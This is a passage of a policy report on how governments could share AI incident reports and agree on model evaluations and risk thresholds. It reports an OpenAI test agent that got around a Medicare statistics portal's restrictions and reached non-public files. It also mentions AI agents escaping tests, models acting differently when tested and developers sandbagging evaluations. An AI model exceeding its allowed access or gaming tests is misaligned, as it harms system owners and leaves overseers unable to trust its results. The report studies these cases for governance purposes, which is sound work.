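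The WHO can also act on unofficial reports, for example from doctors, journalists or other governments. It asks the state concerned to verify them, and the state has 24 hours to give a first reply. If the state refuses to cooperate, the WHO can share what it knows with other governments when the danger justifies it.

States added these powers in 2005 because of SARS. The disease appeared in southern China in November 2002, but the WHO received no official report until February 2003. The older regulations required states to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever.

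The new powers helped when COVID-19 appeared, but information still arrived late through the official route. On 31 December 2019, WHO staff found a notice on the Wuhan health commission's website about a cluster of pneumonia cases. They asked China for information the next day and received it on 3 January, after the 24-hour deadline for a first reply had passed.

States amended the regulations in 2024, and the changes took effect in September 2025. The amendments add a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", and require each state to name an authority to coordinate its work under the regulations. They keep the 24-hour deadline and set no penalty for missing it. The United States rejected the amendments.

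### Air crashes

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, governs the investigation of air accidents. The state where a crash happens must quickly notify the states where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and built. Each may send a representative to join the investigation. A preliminary report is due within 30 days and a final one within 12 months if possible.

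Under the annex, investigators' sole objective is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame or liability. Prosecutors can still bring cases, but the annex restricts their access to cockpit recordings and witness statements so that crews can speak openly.

This arrangement works less well when the investigating state caused the crash. Iran's armed forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran on 8 January 2020, killing 176 people. Iranian officials blamed a technical fault for three days before admitting what had happened. Specialists read the flight recorders in France, but not until July. Canada, which had lost dozens of citizens, dismissed Iran's final report as inadequate. A government investigating an AI incident that involved its own military would have a similar conflict of interest.

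### Hotlines and encounters at sea

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. In June 1963, the two governments agreed to set up a direct link. It used text rather than voice, which gave translators time and left a written record. In June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, and the US navy sent aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the link to explain to Moscow why the aircraft were flying.

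The hotline agreement did not require either government to report anything. A separate 1971 agreement required each side to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war.

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union banned mock attacks on the other side's ships, set common signals and required advance notice of dangerous exercises. Officers from the two navies met every year to review incidents. Serious encounters became rarer, and the meetings continued through the hostility of the early 1980s. The agreement did not end deliberate provocation, and in 1988 two Soviet warships bumped two American ones in the Black Sea.

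A direct link also depends on the other side answering. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

### A possible chain for AI incidents

An AI treaty could combine parts of these agreements. The table shows one version, which no government has adopted. Its deadlines follow those in the older agreements where suitable ones exist.

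| Step | What the sender provides | Deadline | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer to national contact point | What the model did, when, which systems it reached, whether it is still running, and which countries may be affected | 24 hours after discovery | The contact point and the agencies that must respond |
| Contact point to affected governments and an international body | The same facts, with an assessment of the danger | 48 hours to assess the report, then 24 hours to notify | Affected governments' contact points; the body's duty staff |
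| Request for technical assistance | Logs, signs of intrusion and, if needed, access for outside experts | Prompt reply to the request | Only those who help, under confidentiality rules |
| Investigation report | Sequence of events, causes and corrections | 30 days for a preliminary report; 12 months for a final one | All parties, without details that would help attackers |
| Public notice | What happened, who may be affected and how they can protect themselves | At once if people must act; otherwise once the weakness is closed | Everyone |

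The first message has to be short because the warning is most useful before anyone understands the cause. Technical details need more protection. A full description of how a model broke into a system also shows how to repeat the attack, so at first only the affected government and those helping it should have it.

AI has no international body like the IAEA or the WHO that could relay incident reports between governments. Two governments can notify each other directly, but fifty would struggle to do so. A central body could also compare reports from different countries. It would need the power to act on unofficial reports, as the WHO can, because otherwise it would learn only what governments chose to tell it.

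### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, OpenAI was testing an agent by having it research public spending on medicine. The agent sought data from a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The portal refused some of its requests, but the agent got around the restrictions. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it accessed both public and non-public files (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI described the contents as aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

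TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dates. OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, during a review of its models' misbehaviour. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal, at a public address that researchers normally use to report software flaws. Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber-intelligence agency, on 15 September. Albanese announced the breach just over a week later.

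OpenAI had an earlier chance to raise the matter in person. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, about a week before the formal notice, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*.

The email came 84 days after the breach. OpenAI took 54 days to notice the breach, so a duty to notify could have shortened only the remaining 30. Under the chain in the table, OpenAI would have told a US contact point by 12 August. The US government would have had until 14 August to assess the report and until 15 August to tell Australia. The message would have gone to a staffed contact point, so the Signals Directorate could have learned of the breach a month earlier than it did.

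That timetable assumes the breach met the treaty's definition of an incident. Marles called its impact "relatively minor", and under a test like the nuclear convention's, the US government could have decided that the breach did not matter enough for Australia's safety to require notification. The WHO's four questions, adapted to AI, would probably have required it, because two yes answers are enough. The effect was not serious and was unlikely to lead to trade restrictions. But the event was unusual: Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) described it as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. It could also have spread, because the same model might treat another country's website the same way.

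Earlier notice would probably not have reduced the damage, which was small and nearly two months old when OpenAI found it. But Australia could have secured the portal sooner. Information Age reports that the portal was outdated and that the responsible minister has since asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected platform. Officials could also have checked sooner whether the agent had misused three other Australian sites. Marles later said its activity on those sites appeared normal. Other governments could have searched their own records for similar intrusions.

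The 54-day delay before discovery would need a different remedy, such as requiring developers to keep and regularly review records of what their agents do. Australia's own systems also missed the intrusion, and Albanese said the investigation would examine why.

On 10 November Australia's Albanese government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. One is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Some headlines overstated this, including The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the published review neither creates a duty nor sets a start date. Ministers do seem to intend a law, and OpenAI and Anthropic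 have both told Australia's parliament that they support a reporting duty, according to the Romanian article *Inteligența artificială a accesat fără autorizație un sistem guvernamental*.

A law of this kind could require foreign companies to report to Australia directly rather than through the US government. This may be quicker than a treaty for a country with an attractive market. It would help less when a developer does not know which countries its agent has reached, and small states may lack the leverage to enforce it.

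### The US–China channel

The best-known plan for governments to warn each other about AI incidents is a political promise between the United States and China. Their first official dialogue on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, did not continue after the US administration changed. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to the talks being run by generalist diplomats and White House officials, without institutions that had technical expertise in frontier models and authority over them.

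The idea came up again in September 2026. US Treasury Secretary Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng on 20 September. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported a proposal for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. Trump and Xi agreed to a channel at their Washington summit later that week.

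*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from the two governments. Both promise a "bilateral communication channel", which the White House said was for "SI incidents" and China's State Council said was for "AI incidents". SI stands for super intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI, so the difference may be only one of vocabulary. But neither announcement defines an incident, and a lawyer drafting a treaty would have to ask whether an "SI incident" could involve an ordinary chatbot.

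According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the channel would be direct and carry alerts about serious incidents. He also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

The channel was still not operational in mid-November. VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the two governments had so far relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. Public statements did not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). By comparison, the 1963 hotline agreement specified the cable route, the equipment and who would supply it.

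Without agreed criteria, an alert could cause the misunderstanding it was meant to prevent. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack. If a Chinese AI agent escaped from a test and entered an American power company's network, for example, US officials would have to decide whether to believe a message calling it an accident. That decision would be easier if earlier messages about smaller incidents had proved accurate. The annual naval meetings under the 1972 agreement gave US and Soviet officers that kind of experience with each other, which a channel used only for emergencies would not provide.

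Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, as reported by The Straits Times, did not mention the channel. Xinhua, China's state news agency, quoted Xi as telling Trump that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). By early December, there was no public sign that the channel had begun to operate.

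### Governments cannot pass on what they do not know

Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute and the AI policy researcher Simon Hedlin argue in the Slovenian newspaper Delo that governments would have little to share, even through a fully staffed channel, if companies did not report to their own governments. No US federal law requires AI developers to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and bills that would do so have stalled in Congress. Under California's law, reports go to a state office rather than the federal government.

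The White House accord that leading AI companies signed in September commits them to finding and fixing safety problems. But Lee and Hedlin note that it does not require them to notify regulators and sets no reporting deadlines. Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which is not a regulator, is developing ways for the government to receive reports of breaches.

Officials and the signatories met on 3 December to set dates for carrying out the accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year. They also agreed to announce a process for preventing models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. These controls could well have caught the Medicare breach sooner, but none of the commitments CNA lists would have required OpenAI to tell the US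 government about it.

China's government has more power over its companies. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that Chinese rules already require incident reporting. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Separate official guidelines for generative AI services sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity.

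Chinese officials may still not learn what a foreign government would most need to know. Zhang and colleagues observe that the current measures mainly target harmful content and conventional security problems rather than catastrophic risks. Lee and Hedlin add that several agencies share oversight of AI and that some lack technical staff. Many of the best specialists work in research institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models or internal logs. A Chinese developer that publishes a model's weights loses much of its ability to see how people use or modify the model.

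The United States therefore needs a law that requires companies to report incidents, while China mainly needs to give one agency both the expertise and the authority to assess the reports. Asia Society finds that the United States lacks such an agency too. The Commerce Department's testing centre knows the most about evaluating frontier models, but it has no power over companies and relies on voluntary agreements.

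Until that changes, a Chinese official may learn more about American incidents such as the Hugging Face breach from company blogs than from the channel.

### Why a state would report its own failure

Sceptics argue that no government will report its own weaknesses, least of all to a rival. A report can embarrass ministers, invite lawsuits and reveal what a country's best models can do. States that report honestly can also suffer for it. South African scientists identified the omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, and their government announced it promptly. Within days, dozens of countries had restricted travel from southern Africa.

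Governments have the least reason to hide incidents that have already crossed a border, because the victim may find out anyway, as Hugging Face did in July. When concealment is likely to fail, reporting early does less damage than being exposed, as the Soviet government learned after the Chernobyl accident in 1986. But computer intrusions are easier to miss than radioactive fallout, and Australia failed to notice the one on its own portal. Reporting duties therefore work better if potential victims also monitor their systems and can tell an international body what they find.

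Treaty drafters can also limit what a state has to reveal. A first alert about an escaped agent can give the time, the affected systems and the signs of intrusion without describing how the developer trained the model. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by EconoTimes, suggested that the United States and China could begin by exchanging limited technical information that leaves out sensitive details. Nuclear states accepted a notification duty that exempted their weapons. An AI treaty would probably need a similar exemption for military systems, which would exclude some of the most dangerous accidents.

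Governments can also make reporting less risky for companies. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Australia is expected to give companies that report on time some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics. Other governments could offer technical help in return for an early report, and could agree not to impose trade restrictions beyond what the danger requires. The health regulations already contain a similar limit, but it did not protect South Africa from such restrictions.

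Governments would be least likely to report incidents that stay inside one company or country, such as an AI system's escape that staff stop in time or a theft of model weights that nobody outside has noticed. They have strong reasons to keep these incidents quiet and run little risk of exposure. Under a treaty that relied on voluntary reporting, they would probably disclose few of them.

Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system through which American pilots, controllers and mechanics report near misses and mistakes. NASA removes the names before sharing the reports, and the aviation regulator normally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reports within ten days. An international body could collect reports of AI near misses from companies in the same way. Anonymity would be harder to protect, however, because there are so few frontier developers that a reader could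 often guess which one had sent a report.

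## What a shared evaluation measures

Governments receive incident reports only after something has gone wrong. Tests could reveal problems earlier, ideally before a company releases a model. But governments can act together on a test result only if they know their institutes measured the same thing. In the first joint testing exercise, three national institutes gave the same model the same school mathematics problems and got different scores.

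### Ability, safeguards and behaviour

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Evaluators use benchmarks to learn quite different things about a model, as they do with hacking.

In a capability evaluation, testers find out whether a model can do something at all, such as break into a computer. They want its best performance, so they may switch off its filters and give it good tools, as OpenAI did in the test that led to the Hugging Face breach. In a test of safeguards, they leave the filters on and try to trick the model into helping an attacker. In a test of behaviour, or propensity evaluation, they give the model ordinary work and watch what it does unasked. For example, the agent that got around the restrictions on Australia's Medicare portal was only supposed to research spending on medicine.

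A good result on one of these tests is weak evidence of how a model will do on the others. A model that refuses every request for help with hacking may still be very capable of hacking, which matters once someone steals its weights or removes its safeguards. If a treaty required states only to "test for cyber risk", one government could report how often a model refuses and another could report how often a model breaks into systems, and both would have complied.

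The most detailed guidance that governments have agreed on mainly covers capability. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a group of government testing bodies. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) deals with automated evaluations, in which software, often another AI model, marks the answers. It leaves out tests of safeguards and behaviour, and most issues specific to testing agents.

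### What two institutes have to fix

Suppose two institutes test the same model for hacking ability, and one reports a score of 40% and the other 60%. They may have used different versions of the tasks or different harnesses, meaning the software, tools and instructions around the model. A model usually does better when its harness lets it run code and keep notes.

Scores also depend on how many tokens an agent may use on a task, which evaluators normally cap. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) varied that cap for frontier models on seven benchmarks, success rates rose by up to 25% with more computing time, The Decoder reported. Newer models gained the most, so a cap that was generous for last year's models may be too low to show what this year's can do. METR (2026) suggests that a raw score is good enough where extra spending hardly changes it. Otherwise, the measure has to account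 for spending.

The number of attempts can change a result even more. If a model solves a task in 10% of independent attempts, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − 0.9^*k*, or 65% for ten attempts. One institute could report 65%, using a measure called pass@k, while another averaged the same ten attempts and reported 10%. Pass@k is more useful for judging the risk from an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, and the average is more useful for judging an assistant that has to be right the first time.

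Institutes also need to agree on the language of the tasks and on the grader. If a model does the grading, people have to check a sample of its marks.

NAAIMES advises evaluators to score all answers the same way, but lets them vary the conditions under which models answer to suit the evaluation's purpose. To find out which instructions work better, evaluators hold everything else constant. To find out the most a model can do, they may have to adapt the instructions to it, because wording that helps one model can hamper another. They should tune the instructions on one part of the tasks, typically 70–80%, and report results only from the rest, because scores on the tasks used for tuning would partly reflect the tuning itself.

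### The three joint exercises

The Network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and has published three joint exercises. All three were meant to improve testing methods, so their scores do not establish whether a model was safe.

| Exercise | Models tested | Tasks and languages | Leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics; reading comprehension; a multilingual benchmark in 14 languages | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore |
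| February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Harmful requests and attempts to bypass safeguards in ten languages; hacking | Singapore and Japan (languages); United Kingdom (hacking) |
| July 2025 | Anonymised models run as agents | Data leaks and fraud in nine languages; hacking | Singapore (leaks and fraud); United Kingdom (hacking) |

In the 2024 pilot, Singapore's institute scored Llama at 89.9% on the mathematics problems, the UK's at 94.8% and the US's at 96.4%. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) traced the gap to how each institute's software extracted the final answer from the model's text and how much text the model could write while reasoning. After the institutes compared code and logs, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

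The reading comprehension scores differed because the three teams prompted the model differently, not because of a bug. The UK team gave basic instructions and no worked examples, and the model scored 73.3. The Singapore team added four examples, and the model scored 77.5. The US team had the model reason step by step and spent longer refining the instructions, and the model scored 82.7. All three scores were accurate, but if a treaty had set a threshold of 80, only the US team would have found that the model crossed it.

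The second exercise focused mainly on language. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore ran more than 6,000 newly translated prompts, while Japan and Australia repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin on slightly different computing set-ups. Safeguards in most other languages were a little weaker than in English, though within about 10–15%. In several languages, including Cantonese and Kiswahili, a model sometimes opened with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway. An automated grader can easily mistake such an answer for a refusal.

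The British-led hacking tests went more smoothly than the pilot. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, credits agreeing on instructions beforehand and using one software framework, Inspect, which saved time when members reviewed the results.

The third exercise tested agents instead of chatbots, and its scores are harder to interpret. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* gives a pass rate of about 40% in English for the tests of data leaks and fraud. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or, in some scenarios, by being unable to operate its tools, so a failure doesn't necessarily mean that the agent behaved dangerously. The two models that graded the agents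 disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases, and in most languages they were too lenient.

In the hacking tests, the UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia all started with ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt, then each changed something. Doubling the token limit brought almost no extra successes with these models. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, hurt one model's performance and barely affected the other's. The test computers had faults in 13–40% of the tasks that the agents failed, so the scores may have understated the agents' ability.

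Singapore and South Korea later followed up on data leaks by themselves. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) covers 12 routine office tasks, such as onboarding a new employee, in which the agent may pass information to the wrong person even though nobody is attacking it.

### What the members agree on, and who is absent

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of consensus that the Network set out in February 2026. Evaluators should state what they are testing before they start, and document their methods so that others can repeat the work. They should decide whether to measure a model's best or typical performance, check their results for faults, and describe each evaluation separately. Reports should give the uncertainty and include headline findings that a non-specialist can follow. Tests should take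 account of different languages and cultures.

Members left five questions open:

- whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm
- what to test first when money and time are short
- how much to publish
- how flexible report templates should be
- how to test whole products instead of the models inside them

In July, three members gave their own answers, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. France's institute would start from the decision the result is meant to inform. Canada's would publish methods but withhold dangerous datasets and ways around safeguards. Singapore's would test the complete product under realistic conditions.

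The best-practice document, published the same month, advises outside evaluators and is not binding on governments. It excludes guidance on how to interpret results, which a treaty would need most because the parties would have to agree on what they must do in response to a given score.

The Network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. India, Brazil and China are not members. China's absence matters most because it is the only serious rival to the United States in frontier AI. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), a statement from the US standards agency, says American participation is meant partly to "counter authoritarian influence", so a US invitation to China seems unlikely.

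Members can still download and test Chinese models whose developers publish the weights. But Chinese officials would have had no part in choosing the method and could dismiss an unwelcome result for that reason. If the US and China share testing practices through their planned channel, as Bessent said he expected, they would be comparing methods outside the Network.

### Who designs the tests and who can run them

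Membership alone does not give a country the means to check a result. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) codes each member's role in each of the three exercises, for a total of 29 records. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models, and Singapore and the UK did both in all three.

The participants other than the leads shared the work unevenly. Australia ran tests in both later exercises. France helped to design both and ran tests in one. The EU's AI Office ran hacking tests that others had designed. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the July 2025 exercise, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and led the analysis. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise. Canada is rich, so national income cannot fully explain the uneven division of work.

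Seven of the 29 records contain no role because the pilot's report names only its three leads. The others rest on published reports that may cover the leads more fully than everyone else. The documents also cannot show whether Canada and Kenya wanted to run models. The results were weakest in the third exercise's tests in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, where the automated graders disagreed with people most often. Telugu and Hindi are Indian languages, and the Network had no Indian member when it graded them.

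A country that has never run the tests has to rely on another country's score, so a treaty would need to specify what access evaluators get. Adan and colleagues measure access against AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluators. At minimum, evaluators must be free to ask the model any question, and ideally they also have access to its internal workings. They also need enough compute and time, and control over their methods and how they present their findings.

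The joint exercises mostly avoided this problem, because all but one of the models under test had published weights. The leading American models do not have published weights, so outsiders usually get access through company programmes. The programmes that Adan and colleagues examined grant access one project at a time, with no automatic renewal, and none of the commercial ones discloses its rules on what researchers may publish. Evaluators who depend on such programmes have a reason to avoid annoying the company. A treaty could remove that reason by obliging each state to give designated evaluators, including some from other parties, a legal right to test frontier models repeatedly and report what they find.

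### One model, two scores

Even with full access, evaluators can get very different scores from one model. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of the games. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, published two scores for it on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

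The lower score came from the Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The higher one came from the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories instead of relying on the model's notes. The two best scores also used different reasoning settings, but that explains little of the gap. With both harnesses at the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% and 98.6%. The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000, so a common spending limit would not have closed the gap.

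OpenAI had already argued in July that the benchmark's usual harness was unfair to its models. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games once it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. OpenAI uses both settings in its own products. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as the like-for-like comparison between companies and now publishes both results.

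Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, even though Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not. The Next Web admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage made this mistake. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large jump.

A treaty should use the 62.7% figure to compare models from different countries or follow progress over time, and the 99.9% figure to warn governments about what a model can do. OpenAI documents the settings behind the higher score, so any customer can use them, and a government that relied on the lower score would badly underestimate the model.

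Using the higher figure creates a problem, because a developer that wanted to stay below a threshold could give evaluators a poor harness or never build a good one. Other people may then get more out of the model than its developer did. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level with a harness built by Nvidia, according to The Next Web. A treaty should therefore count the highest score that any designated evaluator reaches within an agreed budget. Countries with the best evaluators would tend to find the highest scores, so their companies would face restrictions first unless evaluators could also test foreign models.

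### Why a named benchmark would age

A treaty that named ARC-AGI-3 as its test would already need changing, because a score of 99.9% leaves almost no room to tell better models apart. Evaluators call such a benchmark saturated. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, is also saturated. The best model solved about 5% of it in July 2025. In September 2026 Astra solved 97.6%, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (*The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, 2026). Ratifying a treaty can easily take longer than the 14 months between those results.

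The two scores also come from different sets of problems, because many of the original problems had errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a June update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven. If all 19 had counted a right answer as wrong, a model that solved every problem correctly would have scored 62%, too low to trigger a treaty duty that began at 70%.

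SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming tasks, had similar faults. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training. Faulty tests lower a model's score and familiar problems raise it, so nobody can tell from the total whether it is too high or too low, or by how much.

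### Three remedies

Secret tasks that change regularly would stop developers from training on the test, but they would also make mistakes harder to find. FrontierMath's problems were unpublished, and the errors in Tier 4 lasted almost a year. Secrecy is also difficult to keep, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers receives every task an evaluator sends. China would be unlikely to accept restrictions based on questions that only American and British officials had read. The parties could write the tasks jointly, let each government inspect a random sample, and then retire the tasks in that sample. Each new set might be easier or harder than the last, so evaluators would have to run some older models on both sets to keep the scores comparable.

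A treaty could instead specify a method in its technical annex and leave the choice of test to a committee. The annex would describe the ability to be tested, such as breaking into a defended company network without human help. It would also set the minimum budget and number of attempts, the settings evaluators must try, and how often people check the grader. This annex would go out of date much more slowly than a list of benchmarks, and the parties could still update it by vote. But evaluators would still have to use judgement in applying the method. In the 2024 reading-comprehension test, three friendly institutes followed the same broad strategy and got scores more than nine points apart.

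Under mutual recognition, each state would accept results from the others' approved evaluators. OECD countries have done this for chemicals since 1981. They must accept one another's safety data if the laboratory followed agreed test guidelines and good laboratory practice, which national inspectors check. A similar arrangement for AI would let companies avoid repeating tests, and governments wouldn't have to hand over secret tasks or open their models to foreign officials. But each state would have to trust a rival's evaluators to look hard for dangerous abilities in that rival's own best models. The evaluators would also have to test carefully, since some models behave differently when they can tell that they are being tested.

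The annex is the best foundation because the other two remedies depend on it. A committee needs an agreed method to write new tasks, and inspectors need one to approve a laboratory. Secret tasks could follow soon. Mutual recognition between rivals should wait until their evaluators have tested the same models and got similar results. American and Chinese institutes could begin with one open-weight model from each country, since neither would need the other's permission or secrets. If their scores differed by six points, as Singapore's and the American institute's did in 2024, the institutes would have to show each other their code to find out why.

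## When a test result should trigger action

Even if American and Chinese institutes agreed on a model's score, a treaty would still have to specify which score requires a government to act and who decides whether a model has reached it.

An indicator is something observable that changes as risk changes. A threshold is a value of the indicator that the parties set in advance. A trigger is an observed value or event that obliges a party to act. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, the indicator is training compute, the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and crossing it triggers extra duties for the model's provider. Some triggers are events that need no numerical threshold, such as the theft of a frontier model's weights.

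Setting the threshold in advance makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, warn that companies have strong incentives to argue in hindsight that a risk is acceptable. A government whose leading company has just built the world's best model would have the same incentive. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, suggests that the two countries negotiate when to slow down instead of how fast AI may advance. The warning signs she proposes include rapid growth in the AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate evaluations, and unusual jumps in chip use.

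### What to measure

| Indicator | What it predicts | How early it warns | How a developer could game it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Roughly how capable a model will be | Before training starts | Get more ability from the same compute, or under-declare it | Inspectors with data-centre records |
| Measured capability | What the model could do if misused or out of control | Partway through training at the earliest | Test with a weak harness, or train the model to fail | Evaluators with access to the model |
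| Observed behaviour | Whether the model will evade controls | During training and internal use | Train away the visible signs, or stop looking | Anyone with the developer's logs |
| Incident counts | Whether safeguards fail in practice | After something has gone wrong | Leave incidents undetected or unreported | Regulators and, for some incidents, victims |
| Expert judgement of risk | The likelihood and severity of harm | At any stage | Pick sympathetic experts, or withhold evidence | Other experts who see the same evidence |

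Compute gives the earliest warning, since developers plan large training runs well ahead. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) prefer compute to tests as the trigger for a pause because tests for particular dangers can miss others that nobody has thought of.

But a fixed compute threshold goes out of date as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year (an invented rate), a model that took 10^26 FLOP today would take 1.25 × 10^25 three years later. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel revise the threshold when a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than its predecessors. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a stricter regime, in which states would also restrict research that makes the threshold less effective. This is a demanding requirement, because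 the same research makes ordinary AI cheaper. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that better data and algorithms would keep improving models even under a low compute cap.

It is also hard to choose the compute threshold. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) put the frontier at 10^25 FLOP, although Llama 3.1 had used nearly four times as much the year before. Koessler and colleagues would use compute only to pick out models that need closer examination, and would then use measured capability to decide whether a developer must add safeguards or pause. This makes better use of both indicators, because compute is easy to count but a poor guide to danger, and capability tests are too expensive to run on every model.

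Several companies already have capability thresholds, but some do not say what they will do when a model crosses one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) checks whether each risk indicator has a matching safeguard, in the form "if the model can do this, then we will do that". One company scored 6% on that part. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) is more systematic. It uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" as limits beyond which a developer must suspend development or deployment. A treaty would need something like the yellow line, because a government that learns of a dangerous ability only when the model has it may act too late.

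In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as an indicator that falls between compute and capability. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in text held back from its training, and lower is better. A model that could always narrow the next token to two equally likely options would have a perplexity of 2. OpenAI tracks the logarithm, which was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Models below 0.8 have shown major new abilities in hacking and mathematics. Perplexity improves with better data and methods as well as with more compute, so it reflects progress that a FLOP count misses.

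However, nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which perplexity value. Pachocki expects more to appear between 0.68 and 0.7 but does not know what they will be, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* lists his own reservations, including that companies use different datasets and that step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 while abilities rose. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published values, because they come from the company's internal code. An institute could solve this by running every company's base model on text that the institute keeps secret. Perplexity could then be a better filter than compute, but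 it would be a poor trigger by itself, and OpenAI proposes combining it with other tests.

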